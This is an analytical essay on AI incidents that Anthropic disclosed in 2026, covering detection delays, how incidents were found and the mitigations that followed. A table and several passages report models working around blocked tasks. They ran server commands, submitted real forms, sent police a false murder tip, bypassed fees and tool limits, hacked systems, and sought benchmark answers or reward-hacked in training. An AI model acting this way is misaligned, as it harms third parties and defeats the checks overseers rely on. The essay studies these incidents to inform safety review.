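Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides the minor incidents into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic says these incidents had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the intrusions. Search Engine Journal gives more detail on the tasks and settings.

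| Task | Setting | What stood in the way | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse data with a university's public tool | Evaluation | The tool returned an error | Ran commands on the university's server |
| Fill in a practice government form | Evaluation | The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it | Submitted the real form |
| Fill in web forms, stopping before submission | Evaluation | Nothing, but the model expected another confirmation page | Submitted several |
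| Invent and perform example tasks on random web pages | Automated test | Nothing, and the instructions didn't rule out forms | Sent police a false tip |
| Work out where a photograph was taken | Evaluation | The model couldn't click through an online map | Took the map data directly from the server |
| Get data from a state agency | Internal use | The agency charged a fee | Queried the database without paying |
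| Open web pages | Evaluations or internal use | The tool limited the length of addresses | Used link shorteners |

In five of these seven cases, the model worked around something that blocked its task, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The same thing happened in at least three of the four intrusions, where two models couldn't reach their assigned targets and one couldn't abort its task. The combination of a blocked task and live internet access is therefore the obvious one to review first.

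The evidence for that cell is weaker than it looks. In July and September, Anthropic searched specifically for internet access, so it was bound to find incidents on the internet and would have missed a cluster offline. The seven cases are also only examples, and some cover many runs. Without the number of blocked tasks in which a model stopped, nobody can calculate how often persistence leads to an incident. Search Engine Journal reports that public web-search benchmarks use the live internet by default, so the number of opportunities for incidents may be very large.

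Anthropic did publish rates for an earlier incident, which The Decoder describes. On a web-research benchmark, 18 runs of Opus 4.6 independently began looking for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the research. The rate was 0.24% when one agent worked alone and 0.87% when several worked together. Comparable rates for blocked and unblocked tasks would make the October cases much more useful.

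The two form-filling errors need different fixes, though both models submitted a form. One model disregarded a clear instruction because it misjudged which page was last. The model that sent the false tip had no instruction against submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Clearer instructions might prevent another false tip, but they wouldn't help a model that misjudges which page is last.

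The number of visa applications is less certain than the incident itself. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* attributes the figure of 20 to unnamed sources cited by *The New York Times*.

Publication dates are a misleading guide to when the incidents happened. Anthropic published its disclosures between 30 July and 9 October, but the incidents date back to January. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September but covers intrusions that took place between April and July.

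### Seventy-two days for a false tip

Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the false tip on 18 July. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene of an unsolved killing, although the web page didn't describe a suspect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports the dates given by the police. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. It had given notice of the July intrusions three days after discovering them.

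The police called the delay unacceptable. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic says the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Both can be right, since a detective who followed up the tip would have lost the same amount of time whatever the model's purpose.

The tip did no harm because the police system classed it as spam, but officials have not explained why it did so. A false tip would have to get past the filter and then a person before it could mislead an investigation. If the filter caught this one by chance, the person would be the only safeguard left. A reviewer would need to know whether the filter reliably catches such messages before deciding how seriously to treat the incident.

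The delay also shows the limits of searching by severity. Anthropic found the tip 19 days after announcing that the wide scan had found nothing else as severe as the four intrusions. The announcement could still be true, since the tip was much less severe. But a search that reports only the worst cases gives a safety team few of the minor incidents it needs to decide what to review.

### Warnings that Anthropic already had

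Anthropic had seen milder forms of both dispositions before. In system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, it had described one model that searched for users' credentials and another that justified price-fixing in a simulated business. These look like precursors, but its tests before release had not shown that models could behave this badly. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real.

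It handled minor failures in training more systematically. In February it discarded three days of one model's training after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks on which models practise) for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for defects. But reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

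Anthropic then tested whether such minor failures can lead to serious ones by training a model on 80 environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public models did.

This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than the railway and mining studies, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It shows what heavy exposure to flawed environments can do, but not what caused the 2026 intrusions. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single root cause, and the behaviour had not become more common during training.

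### Late detection, not prediction

Anthropic's record can't show that minor incidents predicted serious ones, because Anthropic found most of the minor incidents after it had found the intrusions in July and August. The visa submissions began in May, so finding them earlier might have drawn attention to live internet access before some of the intrusions. But the misconfiguration was in a partner's exercises, which a review of government forms might never have reached.

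Incidents came to light in the order that people looked for them. A breach at one company led another to search its own hacking exercises, the results led to a wider search, and the forms and tips were discovered after that. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". They are even weaker evidence than two incidents discovered independently would be, because the first disclosure prompted the search that produced the second.

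Critics judge the delays more harshly. The Next Web points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that the January case wasn't found until August, even with resources few developers have. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. The Next Web also mentions researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites it hadn't disclosed. These reports don't establish how many incidents are missing, but the history of searches for incidents makes it hard to assume that the number is small.

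In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for some high-risk tests. The cut-off will remain until Anthropic can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch this behaviour. It says its new measures blocked every reported case when it tried them. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A harder test would use incidents set aside while the safeguards were being built.

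The cut-off will protect outside websites, but it will also reduce incidents whether or not the models have changed, as AISI's tighter internet controls will. Anthropic has announced no change to web access in its customers' products, where a model whose task is blocked can still reach the live internet. Anthropic could still measure the behaviour by giving models blocked tasks on offline copies of websites.
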